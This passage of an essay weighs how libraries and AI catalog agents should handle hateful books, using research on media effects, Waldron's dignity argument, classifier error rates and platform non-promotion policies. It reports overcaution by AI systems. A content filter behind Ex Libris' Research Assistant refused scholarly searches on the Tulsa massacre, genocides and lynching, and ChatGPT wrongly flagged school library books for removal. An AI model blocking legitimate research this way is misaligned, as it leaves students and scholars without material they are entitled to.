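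Esposito, Rotesi and colleagues (2023), in *Reconciliation Narratives*, studied the same film separately and found that it made public language more patriotic and increased military enlistment. Together the two projects are good evidence that fiction can change what people do. But they measured whole communities, not individual viewers. The counties where violence followed a screening had more racial violence in their past, and Ang suspects that the film helped existing racists to coordinate. Much of the danger may therefore have come from hearing neighbors cheer the Klan in the cinema, which someone reading a borrowed e-book alone does not experience.

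### Experiments on individuals

The study that comes closest to testing one work's effect on one person used the same film. For *Motion Pictures and the Social Attitudes of Children* (1933), Peterson and Thurstone gave 434 pupils in Crystal Lake, Illinois, a questionnaire about Black people, took them to a special showing a week later, and repeated the questionnaire the next day. The average score fell by 1.48 points on a scale from 0 to 11, the largest change in any of their experiments. Five months later, Peterson and Thurstone were able to retest 350 of the pupils, and 62% of the change remained among them.

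These schoolchildren had not chosen the film. Their town had no Black residents, and few of them had ever met a Black person. The account describes no comparison group. This matters because pupils in another town became less favorable to war after seeing *All Quiet on the Western Front*, but eight months later they were more favorable to war than before the film, and the researchers could not explain why. Age may matter less than expected, since a prison drama changed college students' attitudes about as much as high school pupils'. Films could also reduce prejudice. *Son of the Gods*, which has admirable Chinese characters, made pupils friendlier toward Chinese people, and most of that effect lasted 19 months. Two crime films had no measurable effect.

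Modern experiments mostly use shorter material. Soral, Bilewicz and Winiewski (2018), in *Exposure to hate speech increases prejudice through desensitization*, proposed that people who see hateful language repeatedly stop reacting to it, and then think less of its targets. In their surveys of 1,007 Polish adults and 682 adolescents, people who reported seeing more hate speech found it less offensive and were more prejudiced. Because prejudiced people may keep company that exposes them to more of it, the researchers also ran an experiment with about 75 students. According to Pacific Standard's *How Hate Speech Boosts Bigotry and Intolerance*, the students thought they were judging the design of five web forums, and for half of them, one comment in five was hateful. Those students then rated hateful statements as less offensive than the others did, and were less willing to accept minority members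 as coworkers, neighbors or relatives.

The experiment measured a small group of students' attitudes straight after the reading, so it cannot show that the change lasted. It is also a poor model of reading a novel, because the students were doing something else when they came across brief insults, which is closer to scrolling past items on a screen.

*Exposure to hate in online and traditional media* (Madriaza, Hassan and colleagues, 2025) combined the results of 55 studies published by the end of 2021. Across eight experiments with 1,803 participants, exposure increased negative attitudes toward the targeted group by 0.41 standard deviations. If accurate, this would make the average exposed person more hostile than about two-thirds of unexposed people. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.005 to 0.82, and the result depends heavily on one experiment with 96 participants. Without it,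 the estimate falls to 0.19, with an interval that includes zero. When the reviewers adjusted for journals' tendency to publish positive results, the estimate became −0.11, again with an interval that includes zero. They treat that adjustment as exploratory because it is unreliable with so few studies.

The evidence of an effect on violence is weaker. Two experiments found no significant change in support for political violence, and two studies of places found no link between online hate and local hate crimes. Two surveys found that people who see more hateful material are more often violent, but violent people may seek it out. Madriaza and colleagues conclude confidently that exposure harms individuals and society. At least on prejudice, their tables support only the weaker conclusion that hateful material probably makes some people more hostile in some conditions, and nobody knows the average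 effect. The review also shows how fragile this literature is. It records the Polish experiment as reducing the intention to discriminate, but Soral and colleagues reported the opposite. The discrepancy may have arisen because someone read a scale backward.

### One adult and one book

In 53 of those 55 studies, the participants were simply exposed to hateful material. In one of the other two they searched for it, and in the other they took part in forums where people shared it. The research therefore provides little evidence about the patron who asks for *The Last Clean Valley* by title. It is more relevant to the man who wanted something for the train, although he would be reading a whole novel rather than a few comments. The woman renewing her loan sees only a cover and a blurb about a valley under threat, so she encounters nothing hateful unless she opens the book.

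What an operator needs to estimate is the difference that its suggestion makes:

added harm = (extra people who read the book) × (average change in each, compared with what they would otherwise have read)

A patron who was going to borrow the novel anyway adds nothing to the first term. The comparison in the second term matters because entertainment displaces other activities. Ang cites research by Gordon Dahl and Stefano DellaVigna, who found that assaults fell on days when violent films opened, apparently because potential offenders were in the cinema. The man on the train would otherwise read another thriller, which would occupy him just as well without exposing him to contempt.

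A small effect can matter at scale. Suppose a system recommends a hateful book to a million people, one in a hundred borrows it, and one borrower in a thousand becomes noticeably more hostile. That would be ten people. These numbers are invented, and the share who become more hostile could be zero or much higher. But the operator can recommend the book to fewer people without denying it to anyone who asks.

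### Equal standing and visibility

Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher at New York University, argues in *Dignity and Defamation* (2010) that people need to be able to go about their lives without wondering whether others will abuse, exclude or attack them because of their race or religion. He holds that a good society visibly assures all its members of this, and that hateful posters and leaflets damage that assurance even if they change no one's mind. He compares them to libel because they attack a group's reputation as members of society in good standing. He expressly does not argue that laws against such material reduce violence or reform bigots.

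Waldron uses "harm" to mean a loss of status rather than hurt feelings. In *The Harm in Hate Speech*, he says the law should not restrict a cartoon that shows a religious leader as a terrorist, because causing offense is not the same as attacking a group's dignity. He is defending laws like Germany's, which the United States does not have. But the damage he describes does not depend on whether a work is legal, so a library might consider it even where the law permits the book.

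Free-speech theorists have answered Waldron in several ways. Ronald Dworkin argued that a democracy loses some of its right to enforce laws against discrimination if it silences the people who oppose them. Waldron replies that the loss is tiny with proper safeguards, and that bans should cover only settled questions such as race. C. Edwin Baker objected on grounds of autonomy. He argued that hate speech usually does harm through what listeners decide to think, and that a state that blocks it fails to respect speakers and listeners as people who can judge for themselves. Nadine Strossen, a former president of the American Civil Liberties Union, argues that hate speech laws do little to reduce hatred, that officials often enforce them against minorities, and that speaking up against hatred is the better remedy.

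All of them were arguing about what the state may forbid. Dworkin's point is a weak objection to a library that leaves a novel off a list of five suggestions, because the novel's author remains free to publish and argue. Baker's point applies to an agent that hides the novel from a patron who has asked for it. Strossen's practical worry applies to private companies as well as governments, since they too must decide which books are hateful and may decide badly.

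Waldron's argument depends on hate speech being visible to the public. He is most concerned with "visible, public, and semi-permanent announcements" that some people are unworthy of equal citizenship. *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* quotes his description of hate speech as "actions performed in public, with a public orientation". A bookshop's window display fits this description, because passersby see it and know that their neighbors see it too, but a suggestion on one person's phone does not. The man on the train may well feel insulted if the book attacks his own group, but he cannot tell from one private suggestion how his society regards him.

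The effect of making the same suggestion to millions of people may depend on whether they know what others are shown. If the app shows every patron the same five covers, it works much like a shop window. If it personalizes them, a million suggestions could stay invisible to everyone except their recipients. Members of the targeted group might then keep their sense of security while their neighbors read books calling them liars and parasites, a case that Waldron's argument doesn't easily cover. Ruscher, in *Hate Speech* (2024), holds that such expression can legitimize discrimination even where its targets never encounter it, but this claim concerns its effect on other people, so it depends on the uncertain evidence about prejudice.

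Patterns of private suggestions tend to become public, and an operator should assume that they will. Readers share screenshots, and librarians and journalists run test searches, as they did with hoopla. People would then learn that their own library had been recommending a hateful book, perhaps for months. A public library is also one of the institutions through which a society shows people that they belong.

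Evidence on how targeted groups respond is limited. Madriaza and colleagues found that exposure reduced trust between Muslims and non-Muslims by 0.31 standard deviations in two experiments with 248 participants. Three other experiments found no significant change in how much discrimination minority members perceived. Two more, one with Black Americans and one with gay and straight men, found a large increase in depressive symptoms but had only 187 participants in total. These experiments don't directly test Waldron's theory, because he defines dignity as a status and a person can lose status without feeling worse. The findings do give operators a reason not to surprise people with works that attack them.

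### Endorsement and complicity

An intermediary endorses a book if a reasonable reader would take its conduct as approval. It is complicit if it knowingly helps the book to do harm, regardless of how anyone interprets its conduct. Either can occur without the other. The companies that toured *The Birth of a Nation* sold it as a spectacle and took no public position on race, but if Ang is right, they helped to spread the Klan. President Woodrow Wilson added few viewers when he hosted a private screening at the White House in February 1915, but he gave the film the prestige of his office.

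How much approval a suggestion implies depends mainly on what the reader asked for. If a patron asks whether the library has *The Last Clean Valley*, "yes" only states a fact about the catalog. If the graduate student asks for fiction that encourages contempt, naming the novel classifies it as that kind of fiction and implies little approval. The man who wants a thriller can reasonably take the suggestion as approval of the book's craft, but not of its politics. Once he starts reading, he may still think the library should have known what the book contained.

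Recommendations on the home screen look the most like endorsements. The woman renewing her loan gave no criteria for choosing books, so she has to guess why these five are there, and she will probably guess that someone at the library thinks they are worth reading. She can't see the real reasons, which are that the novel is available and that few people have found it. A sentence of praise from the agent would strengthen her impression, whether or not it affected what she borrowed.

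When a vendor such as OverDrive reassures people that librarians have vetted the titles, it asks readers to transfer their trust in librarians to the software's choices. It cannot also rely on the reply, which operators might give, that everyone knows software chooses these titles and that it has no opinions. That reply will become more persuasive as readers get used to such systems.

An operator's complicity depends on what it knows, how much difference its recommendation makes, and what purpose the recommendation serves. An operator that has never heard of a racist novel in its catalog may be careless, but it isn't knowingly helping anyone to spread contempt. After the first well-founded complaint, it can no longer claim ignorance. Its recommendation contributes much more when the patron would never have found the book otherwise than when the patron already knows the title and could buy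 it elsewhere. If the patron studies racism, lending the novel mainly advances the research.

### What readers gain

Everyone who has studied the effects of *The Birth of a Nation* needed access to it, and so does anyone who wants to understand the Klan. Simmons claimed that the white robes honored the Klansmen of the 1860s and 1870s, but according to Ang, the uniform originated in the film, and cross-burning came from the Scottish traditions of Thomas Dixon Jr., whose novel Griffith had adapted. A historian can establish this only by comparing the novel and the film with the historical record. A summary that called both works racist would be accurate but wouldn't show that the Klan had borrowed from them.

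Groups that a work attacks have their own reasons to read or watch it, since it is hard to contest a work without knowing what it contains. The NAACP, the American civil rights organization, campaigned against the film from its release, but it wanted the film banned or cut, not shown to a larger audience. There is also no good evidence that chance exposure turns people into opponents. Madriaza and colleagues combined two experiments and found that exposure had no clear effect on people's willingness to resist hateful content.

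Adults also have a claim to read such works even when doing so serves no useful purpose. The woman who loved *The Last Clean Valley* does not owe the library an explanation, and neither does someone who is merely curious. Asheim's presumption in favor of the reader's judgment and Baker's argument from autonomy both support her claim to read it. Neither entitles her or the novel's author to have the library bring the book to other people's attention.

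These benefits go mostly to people who ask for the work or for something like it, while most of the experiments on harm concern people who did not ask. This difference is a good reason to answer requests fully and to be cautious about unrequested suggestions, even though the evidence on prejudice is weak. However, a cautious system will not show some readers a hateful book that they would have learned from but would never have thought to request.

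## How a system decides that a work is hateful

Any rule about hateful works, even one that only keeps them off the home screen, needs a way to identify them. Nobody will read every title in a catalog of 100,000, so software usually makes the first pass. It gives some information about each work to a classifier or a language model, compares the result with a threshold, and triggers an action, such as hiding the title or sending it to a librarian.

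### What the software reads

Judging a book by its title alone takes the least work. Bookmarked, a company that sells book-screening software to at least 150 Texas school districts, compared titles with complaints on social media and with lists of books that other districts had banned. It did not examine the text of any book, according to K-12 Dive. The chief executive, Steve Wandler, conceded that some of the information it used was "hearsay". Matching titles to lists detects a book's reputation, so it would catch *The Hoax of the Twentieth Century*, which is notorious, but miss *The Last Clean Valley*, which hardly anyone has read. Bans can also lead to more bans. PEN America, a group that campaigns for free expression, found several cases in which AI recommended banning books that were already banned elsewhere, which it called a "snowball effect", as Common Dreams reported.

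A publisher's description adds detail, but publishers write descriptions to sell books. Subject headings, the standard topic terms that catalogers assign, usually record a work's topic and not whether its author approves of it. Reviews often discuss the author's attitude. Texas requires at least two reviews from accredited journals for a school library book, according to Price (2025). Self-published books like those that filled hoopla's catalog seldom get reviews.

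The full text is the best guide to a work's attitude, but an operator may have no right to process it. Bookmarked was planning a version that would flag books by their content once it had dealt with copyright. Even with the full text, software that scores one passage at a time would rate a novel by its worst pages, as Asheim's censor does.

A system can use a classifier, a model trained on examples that people have labeled, to give each work a score, such as 0.83 for hatred. Alternatively, it can send a written question, called a prompt, to a general language model and convert the answer to a yes or no. Both methods depend on somebody's definition of "hateful", and human judges don't always agree even on which videos are extreme. With a classifier, the operator also has to choose the score at which the system acts. A lower threshold catches more hateful works but wrongly flags more harmless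 ones.

### Why a history of racism can look like a racist tract

A history of lynching and a pamphlet in favor of lynching name the same groups, describe the same killings and print the same slurs, and the history may quote the pamphlet at length. Only the pamphlet is hateful, because its author approves of the killings. An author's attitude may be expressed through a few framing words, such as "he falsely claimed", through an argument that runs over several chapters or, in a novel, through which character turns out to be right. A filter that looks for alarming words, or measures how similar a text is to known hateful texts, detects the shared material much more easily than the difference in attitude.

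This problem gets worse when the software has less text. *The Negro Problem* (1903) is a collection of essays by Booker T. Washington, W. E. B. Du Bois and other Black Americans, but its title would also suit a racist tract. *Debating the Holocaust*, one of the books that hoopla removed, has a title that would suit a history. A capable language model should do much better with the full text, because it can follow the argument, but in practice it often gets only a title and two sentences from the publisher.

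### The library search that returned nothing

In the best-documented failure of this kind in a library, the filter did not examine any books. Ex Libris, part of Clarivate, added an AI feature called Research Assistant to Primo and Summon, its two search tools for academic libraries. A language model turns the user's question into a keyword query and sends it to a large shared index of publications. According to Ex Libris' *Getting Started with Primo Research Assistant*, the system then reranks up to 30 results, picks the best five, and has the model write an overview from their abstracts.

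Ex Libris released the Summon version in March 2025. Within a week, librarians reported that it returned only an error for "Tulsa race riot" and "Tulsa race massacre", two names for a white mob's attack on a Black district of Tulsa, Oklahoma, in 1921. Jay Singley, who manages the circulation desk at a North Carolina high school for science and mathematics, spent March and April testing other topics in a preview that students could not see. Singley reports in *We Couldn’t Generate an Answer for your Question* that searches for the Rwandan and Armenian genocides, the Gaza war, lynching and January 6 all failed, as did a search for "covid data", which has nothing to do with hatred or violence.

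Users saw only the sentence that Singley used as a title, without sources or an explanation. McKissock (2025) pointed out in *When AI Shadowbans Research* that the sources were still in the catalog, but the tool did not present them. Ex Libris told librarians that its AI provider enforced the safeguards and that Primo and Summon did not control them. The company suggested rephrasing the query, for example as "tulsa black wall street", which helps only people who already know that name for the district. Librarians asked who the provider was, what its policies were and which topics it blocked, but according to Singley they got no comprehensive answer.

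In a post on July 28, 2025, a week after Singley's appeared, Aaron Tay, a librarian who writes about AI search, traced the refusals to a separate content filter in Azure OpenAI, the Microsoft service that supplied the language model. Tay had first assumed that the model itself was refusing. Tay suspected that the filter was stricter than the model's own safeguards because it exists to protect cautious companies from embarrassing output, whereas a model that refuses too much loses users. In *Guardrails don’t fit with scholarship*, another librarian quotes Tay's main finding and reports trying AI search products from ProQuest, EBSCO and Scite, none of which behaved this way.

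By September 8, a change to the filter's settings had fixed the problem, according to McKissock. So the block depended on a setting that someone in the supply chain could change, although Ex Libris had told librarians that its applications could not control it. On September 24, Winona State University told its users only that many of the affected searches now returned results. The University of Aberdeen's *AI-Powered Searching with Primo Research Assistant* warns that guardrails filter out some topics.

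The filter stopped the request before any search took place, so more accurate labels on the books would have made no difference. A filter like this would probably also stop a graduate student who asks for novels that encourage contempt for a minority. Its mistakes are also hard to notice. Singley searched for the directors of *No Other Land*, an Oscar-winning documentary by Palestinian and Israeli filmmakers, got mostly errors, and could not tell whether the filter or a real shortage of sources caused them. Singley was almost certain that a student who saw the error would change topics and tell nobody. Nobody has measured this, but it is a plausible prediction from someone who works with those students, and it means an operator cannot rely on complaints to learn what a filter blocks. Ex Libris could at least have told users that a filter had stopped the search and that the ordinary catalog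 might still have what they wanted.

### AI and book removals in American schools

Most experience with using AI to screen whole collections comes from American schools. Officials there mainly look for sexual or "profane" passages in children's libraries, so these cases provide little evidence of how accurately AI detects hatred. They are better evidence of what institutions do with the results.

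In 2023 a school district in Iowa used ChatGPT to find books containing "a description or visual depiction of a sex act". The chatbot wrongly identified three books, according to the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute cited by K-12 Dive. The Brennan Center opposes such uses and published Patel's (2023) *Using AI to Comply With Book Bans Makes Those Laws More Dangerous*, which argued that tools like ChatGPT sweep too broadly.

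A Texas law, Senate Bill 13, has required schools since September 2025 to remove "indecent" or "profane" material. In the Houston suburb of Pearland, ChatGPT flagged 57 books, including a graphic adaptation of *Lord of the Flies*, according to beSpacific's *Texas schools are using AI to screen library books*. New Braunfels used or planned to use AI to review more than 3,000 books, and it removed or restricted about 1,500 or moved them to older age groups. PEN America lists *The Underground Railroad*, Colson Whitehead's novel about slavery, and *The Tattooist of Auschwitz* among the removals. PEN America's *The Bills Igniting Book Bans* adds that a Texas district that used AI removed *To Kill a Mockingbird* and 39 other titles.

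A crude hate filter would probably catch the same books, since all three depict racism or persecution. But AI may not have caused these removals. Campaigners who obtained the New Braunfels records believe the district was targeting any book originally written for adults, which would include Whitehead's novel regardless of how it depicts slavery.

In August 2026 Dan Patrick, the lieutenant governor of Texas, promised a law to lower the state ratings of schools that kept such books (Texas Tribune, 2026). He offered schools a list from Recover America, a conservative Christian group, as a guide. Stroshane (2026), in *Debunking the Use of AI to Censor Library Collections*, said the list had 2,266 titles and was primarily AI-generated. The Texas Tribune attributed it to the group without mentioning AI, so it is unclear how much of the work software did. The list includes *Night*, Elie Wiesel's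 account of the Nazi camps, and Maya Angelou's *I Know Why the Caged Bird Sings*. It also includes *Lolita* and *Fifty Shades of Grey*, which librarians said no school would dare to carry, so whoever compiled it probably did not start from what schools own.

Patrick had backed away from the list by September 21, according to the campaign group EveryLibrary in *LT Gov Dan Patrick Just Lost in Texas, Let’s Win In D.C*. But the Dallas district had already told its schools to box up the listed titles and ship them to a central building for review (Anderson, 2026, *Texas Book Ban*).

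Vendors usually reply that people make the final decision, as Wandler did about Bookmarked. Those people may have strong reasons to follow the software. Kasey Meehan of PEN America told K-12 Dive that superintendents and principals fear for their jobs and find it simplest to take the books off the shelves. Review itself can also remove books temporarily. In New Braunfels, students could not borrow 450 books while they were under review. PEN America counts such temporary removals as bans, and the American Library Association does not. This partly explains why PEN's total for the last school year, 11,982, is about twice the association's most recent annual figure. Italie (2026), in *PEN America*, gives both numbers and reports PEN's finding that administrators rely increasingly on AI to choose books for removal.

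### How the wording of a prompt shapes the verdict

Stroshane, who writes for the American Library Association's Office for Intellectual Freedom, argued that a chatbot's judgment of a book depends on how the question is worded. If a district builds a religious or political group's rating scale into its prompt, the answers will reflect that group's values. Stroshane reads *Pico*, a case with no majority opinion, to mean that removing books on that basis is unconstitutional.

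Stroshane asked ChatGPT to "Summarize the educational merits of" each book on Patrick's list, giving the title and author. The chatbot described educational value even in the books Patrick attacked most strongly. Stroshane published the answers for two of them: *Crank*, a novel about drug addiction, and *Let's Talk About It*.

This supports a narrower conclusion than Stroshane drew. The prompt assumes that a book has merits, so a cooperative chatbot will produce some for nearly anything. It might well credit *The Last Clean Valley* with teaching students how propaganda works. The prompt is as leading as a request to list a book's obscenities, though Stroshane called it an objective legal standard. The post also doesn't compare these answers with answers to a hostile prompt about the same books, or with results for books that everyone agrees are worthless. The exercise does help show why nobody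 can evaluate an AI verdict without reading the prompt behind it.

Asheim distinguished the selector, who looks for reasons to keep a book, from the censor, who looks for reasons to reject it. A system asked only for a work's merits or only for its faults takes on one of these roles and will usually find what it was asked for. A better prompt for finding hateful works would ask the system what attitude the work takes toward a group, require quotations that support each side, and allow the answer "unclear". The operator could then test the prompt on works that people have already classified, including histories of racism and novels that oppose racism, and check whether rewording the prompt changes the system's answers.

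Outsiders can run the same checks if they have the prompt's wording. In the first half of 2026, 75 volunteers asked more than 900 Texas districts for records that included the AI systems and prompts the districts had used to review books, according to the Texas Freedom to Read Project's *News & Updates*. People would not have to request a library's prompt if the library published it.

### Why most flags can be wrong

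Even a fairly accurate filter makes many mistakes when it searches for something rare. Suppose, for illustration, that a catalog holds 100,000 titles, of which 200 are hateful, and that a filter detects 88% of the hateful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 176 | 24 | 200 |
| Not hateful | 998 | 98,802 | 99,800 |
| Total | 1,174 | 98,826 | 100,000 |

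share of flags that are correct = 176 ÷ (176 + 998) ≈ 15%

The filter correctly passes 99% of the harmless titles, but there are 499 of those for every hateful one, so its false flags outnumber its correct ones. The share of correct flags depends heavily on how common hateful works are. If the catalog held 2,000 of them, the same filter would make 1,760 correct flags and 980 false ones, so 64% of its flags would be right. A vendor that tests its filter on an even mix of hateful and harmless books will therefore report far better results than a library should expect.

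If the system automatically hides every flagged title, it hides nearly six legitimate works for each hateful one and leaves 24 hateful works in view. The false flags would probably cluster on certain subjects. Suppose 2,000 of the titles deal with racism, genocide or persecution, and 800 of the 998 false flags fall on them. The system would then hide 40% of the library's legitimate books on those subjects, but only about 0.2% of everything else. A rule meant to protect a persecuted group could therefore hide many of the books about its history from patrons who belong to it.

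Raising the threshold reduces wrong flags but misses more hateful works. In a catalog of 200 hateful works and about 100,000 others, a stricter setting that detected 60% of the hateful works and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the others would flag 120 titles correctly and about 100 wrongly, and would miss 80 hateful works.

The original filter is much more useful if a person reviews the titles it flags. About one in seven flagged titles is hateful, compared with one in 500 titles picked at random. One person could review the 1,174 flagged titles in a little over seven weeks, spending 15 minutes on each to read the description, any reviews and a few sample pages. Reading them all in full, at six hours a book, would take about three and a half years. Reviewers will therefore have to rely on samples of the books, and they will make mistakes too.

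They will also never see the 24 hateful titles the filter missed. Random checks are a poor way to find these, since only about one unflagged title in 4,100 is hateful and a check of a thousand would probably find none. Searching by publisher is more promising, since a search for Antelope Hill could have found all of its titles on hoopla.

A growing catalog needs continual review. If hoopla added 30,000 titles in a month, with the same share of hateful works, the filter would flag about 350 of them, and reviewing those would take nearly 90 hours. A library or vendor without that much staff time will build up a backlog and must decide how to treat titles awaiting review. Patrons lose little if the system keeps these titles out of the home screen's five slots, provided someone eventually clears the wrongly flagged histories. Hiding them from search results would repeat what happened in New Braunfels,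 where a book could become unavailable before anyone had judged it.

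## Search results and unrequested suggestions

A library that suspects a novel is hateful still has to decide whether it may appear in title searches, subject searches and unrequested suggestions. Leaving it out of title searches hides it from readers who asked for it. In subject searches, its position usually matters more than whether it appears at all. Leaving it out of home-screen suggestions denies readers nothing, because they weren't looking for it.

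### Searching by title

The first of the five patrons asked whether the library has *The Last Clean Valley*. The agent should say that it does and offer the loan. If it implied that the library didn't have the book, he might buy a copy he could have borrowed, or ask staff to get one from another library. Hiding the book would also prevent little harm, since he already knows about it.

If a system hid every flagged book from title searches, its flagging errors would do the most damage in those searches. A patron who searched by title for a wrongly flagged history of racism would be told that the library did not own it.

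Accurate answers also let outsiders, including critics of hateful books, check what a library holds. Librarians discovered the denial books on hoopla by searching its catalog, and people whom a book attacks may want to know whether their library lends it.

In 2004, an antisemitic website called Jew Watch dropped out of Google's results for the word "Jew", at least for a time. People who searched for the site by name still found it, next to a Google notice about offensive results, J. Weekly reported.

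Autocomplete complicates the distinction between search results and unrequested suggestions. Fortune (2016) reported that in late 2016 Google's autocomplete suggested the query "are Jews evil". Someone who has typed only "are Jews" has not asked that question, so the completion is an unrequested suggestion even though it appears during a search. A catalog can reasonably suggest *The Last Clean Valley* to a patron who has typed "the last clean", but it should not suggest the title to everyone who types "the last".

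### Searching by subject

Jew Watch became notorious in March 2004, when it was Google's top result for "Jew". Google counted links from other websites as evidence that a page was popular and relevant. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* (2020) gives the usual explanations for the site's rank. Antisemites were more likely to use the word "Jew", while other people tended to write "Jewish", and the site had been collecting links for years. Some people also suspected "Googlebombing", in which many sites deliberately link a chosen word to one page to raise that page's rank.

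The Anti-Defamation League, an American group that fights antisemitism, asked Google to consider whether its ranking system needed to change, but told its readers that the result was clearly unintentional. Google declined to change the result by hand. The company said that it "merely reflects what is on the Web" and made exceptions only for pages that broke the law, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Hate Sites Ranks # 1 for "Jew"* (2004). Google co-founder Sergey Brin was aghast at the results but thought imposing his own view would be "a bad technology practice", according to Fortune.

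Google instead used the advertising space above the results to explain what had produced them. Users organized a campaign to link the word "Jew" to Wikipedia's page on Judaism, and that page rose to the top. In 2007 Google introduced an algorithm that weakened Googlebombs of every kind. The employees responsible said they did so because more and more people were mistaking such results for Google's own opinion.

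Google understated its own role when it said that its results merely reflected the web, because it had chosen to rank pages by counting links, and another method would have produced a different order. But it had a good reason not to fix individual results by hand, since fixing the ranking method also improves searches that nobody has complained about.

The same problem returned in December 2016, when the *Guardian* found that a page on Stormfront, a neo-Nazi forum, was the first result for "Did the Holocaust happen". Google initially told Fortune that showing hate sites did not mean endorsing them, and suggested it would leave the results alone. About a week later, it changed its algorithm to favor what it called high-quality, credible content. Search Engine Land's *Google makes change, results are no longer in denial* reported that a US Holocaust Memorial Museum page had replaced the Stormfront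 page in first place, moving it to second. Its *Google’s top results for ‘Did the Holocaust happen’* reported that the Stormfront page had dropped off the first page of results within days, though Google had not banned the site. By January 10, 2017, Mic's *Did the Holocaust happen?* found denial sites at the top again.

Danny Sullivan, who covered the change for Search Engine Land, thought the page had kept its rank so long partly because so few people saw it. People typed the question about 300 times a day, out of 5.5 billion daily Google searches, and hardly any of them would have objected to the page. An operator that tests only common subjects will miss this kind of failure. Besides neutral searches such as "Holocaust history", it should test the wordings that people who already believe a falsehood would use, such as "Holocaust hoax".

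Sullivan also discussed a theory that Google rewarded pages that people clicked. If most people who asked the question already doubted the Holocaust, their clicks would have raised the denial page further. Google denied that clicks affected rankings directly. The theory is still a useful warning for catalogs, because some retrievers learn which items the same people like. If a few dozen patrons and hardly anyone else borrow the same hateful novels, such a retriever may treat the novels as strong matches for one another.

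The Holocaust happened, so a library can rank accurate books about it first without taking sides between respectable opinions. Sullivan warned that if Google removed sites for failing to prove their claims, it might have to remove religious sites too. That is a good argument against removal but a weaker one against reordering, because some book has to come first. Denial books can stay in the list below the histories, and someone who searches for Holocaust denial itself should find them easily.

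Fiction has no equivalent test, because someone searching for thrillers isn't asking whether a minority are liars, and *The Last Clean Valley* fits the genre as well as other thrillers do. An operator can list it in the full results by an ordinary criterion such as date or title. Shorter lists are harder, because a lower rank can remove a book altogether. Moving a book from third place to twelfth makes it less prominent on a results page, but drops it from an agent's list of five. An agent that answers a subject search with a few titles should therefore also link to the complete list.

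### Available but not promoted

Several companies have kept disputed material available while declining to promote it. YouTube adopted such a policy in June 2017, after terrorist attacks in Britain. Videos with inflammatory religious or supremacist content that did not clearly break its rules would stay online behind a warning, but YouTube would not recommend them, run advertisements on them or allow comments. In 2019 it banned much of this material outright, including videos that try to justify discrimination by claiming that one group is superior. A Techdirt case study covers YouTube's removal of historical and educational videos under its new policy on Nazi content that year. Wrongly flagging such a video does far more harm under a ban than under a rule against recommending it, which leaves the video online.

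Reddit's version, called quarantine, has the best measurements. Reddit stops promoting a quarantined forum and makes visitors click through a warning to enter. *Examining the Effects of a Community-Wide Moderation Intervention on Reddit* (2020) used more than 85 million posts to estimate the effect on r/TheRedPill, a misogynist forum, and r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump. The number of newcomers fell by 79.5% and 58% respectively, but existing members used as much misogynist and racist language as before. *Reddit quarantined*, which examined r/TheRedPill and another misogynist forum, r/Braincels, also found a large drop in activity and little or no change in hateful language.

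For a catalog, the effect on newcomers matters more, since readers don't change a novel's text. Fewer newcomers means fewer of the "extra people who read the book" in the earlier formula for added harm. But quarantine combined several measures, so nobody can tell how much of the fall in newcomers came from the warning rather than the loss of promotion. Reddit also hid quarantined forums from people who searched for them by name. The 2020 study observed that quarantine lets a platform censor a community without formally doing so, and that criticism is fair when applied to title searches.

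Spotify's attempt lasted only a few weeks. On May 10, 2018, the company announced that it might remove hateful recordings or not promote them, and might treat artists differently for hateful or especially harmful conduct. It took the singer R. Kelly, whom many women had accused of sexual misconduct, off its own playlists and out of automated recommendations such as Discover Weekly, according to KQED. Listeners could still find and play his songs. Spotify defended the decision by saying it did not censor music for an artist's behavior but wanted "what we choose to program" to reflect its values.

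In June the company withdrew the rule on conduct, calling the language too vague and admitting that artists feared an allegation or a youthful mistake could keep them off a playlist. It kept the rule on hateful content, which it defined as content whose principal purpose is to incite hatred or violence. The withdrawn rule judged artists by their lives, so the episode does not show that non-promotion fails in general, as is sometimes claimed. Asheim had described judging works this way as a habit of censors in 1953. A rule about a work's content avoids the problem, but it still needs a clearer definition than most companies have managed.

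In June 2020, Amazon suspended a paid advertising campaign for *Irreversible Damage*, in which Abigail Shrier argues that social influence is leading many teenage girls to identify as transgender. Fox News obtained an email in which Amazon's advertising staff defended the decision to the publisher, Regnery, on the grounds that the book "claims to diagnose, treat, or question sexual orientation", according to PinkNews' *Amazon refuses to advertise renowned anti-trans journalist’s book* (2020). Amazon continued to sell the book, as the Christian Institute, a British campaign group that sided with Shrier, confirmed in *Amazon accused of ‘enforcing trans orthodoxy’*. Critics consider the book hateful, while its defenders consider it a legitimate argument about medicine.

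Amazon had refused to advertise the book, but Fortune (2022) reported that it still came first when shoppers searched the site for "transgender", and that employees were demanding its removal. The search ranking was still promoting the book. An operator that decides not to promote a work therefore has to apply the decision to every feature that can promote it, including search ranking, home screens, emails and "readers also borrowed" lists.

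Another Amazon case shows how outsiders can exploit such a rule. In early March 2021, Biden White House officials complained about the books Amazon returned in searches for "vaccines". These books were about COVID-19 and were not hateful. Amazon at first rebuffed the officials, according to Fox Business' *Email trove shows Amazon 'censored' vaccine books after pestering from White House*. O'Neil's *Amazon Bowed to White House Pressure to Suppress Books* (2024) recounts that before a meeting on March 9, Amazon staff wondered whether the officials wanted books removed or were more concerned about the order of search results. That day, Amazon applied a "do not promote" setting to anti-vaccine books, according to The Washington Times (2024).

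The House Judiciary Committee, then led by Republicans, called the wider episode coercion. Whether or not that is the right legal description, customers could not have detected the change, because the books remained on sale and the emails only became public in February 2024, almost three years later. An author will notice when a shop removes their book, but a setting that stops the shop from recommending it may leave no visible sign. A public library that adopts such a setting should publish the rule and the list of titles it covers.

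### Whether an unpromoted book is hidden

In a huge catalog, a book is in effect hidden if the system shows it only to people who already know about it. Fiske's librarians kept some of their books under the front desk, where patrons rarely found them. Ranking harmful items lower can hide them in a similar way. In *Re-ranking Using Large Language Models for Mitigating Exposure to Harmful Content*, Oak, Haroon and colleagues (2025) prefer lower ranking to deletion because it preserves diverse viewpoints and freedom of expression. They also expect it to work because people seldom look at items far down a list. But that same habit reduces the author's readership, so a company can't claim that a lower rank greatly reduces exposure while losing the author almost no readers.

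The usual reply is that no author is entitled to promotion. Suppose a library has 100,000 titles and its app shows five on the home screen. A patron who opened the app every day for a year and never saw the same title twice would see 1,825 titles, less than 2% of the collection. A book left out of the suggestions would therefore be in the same position as nearly every other book.

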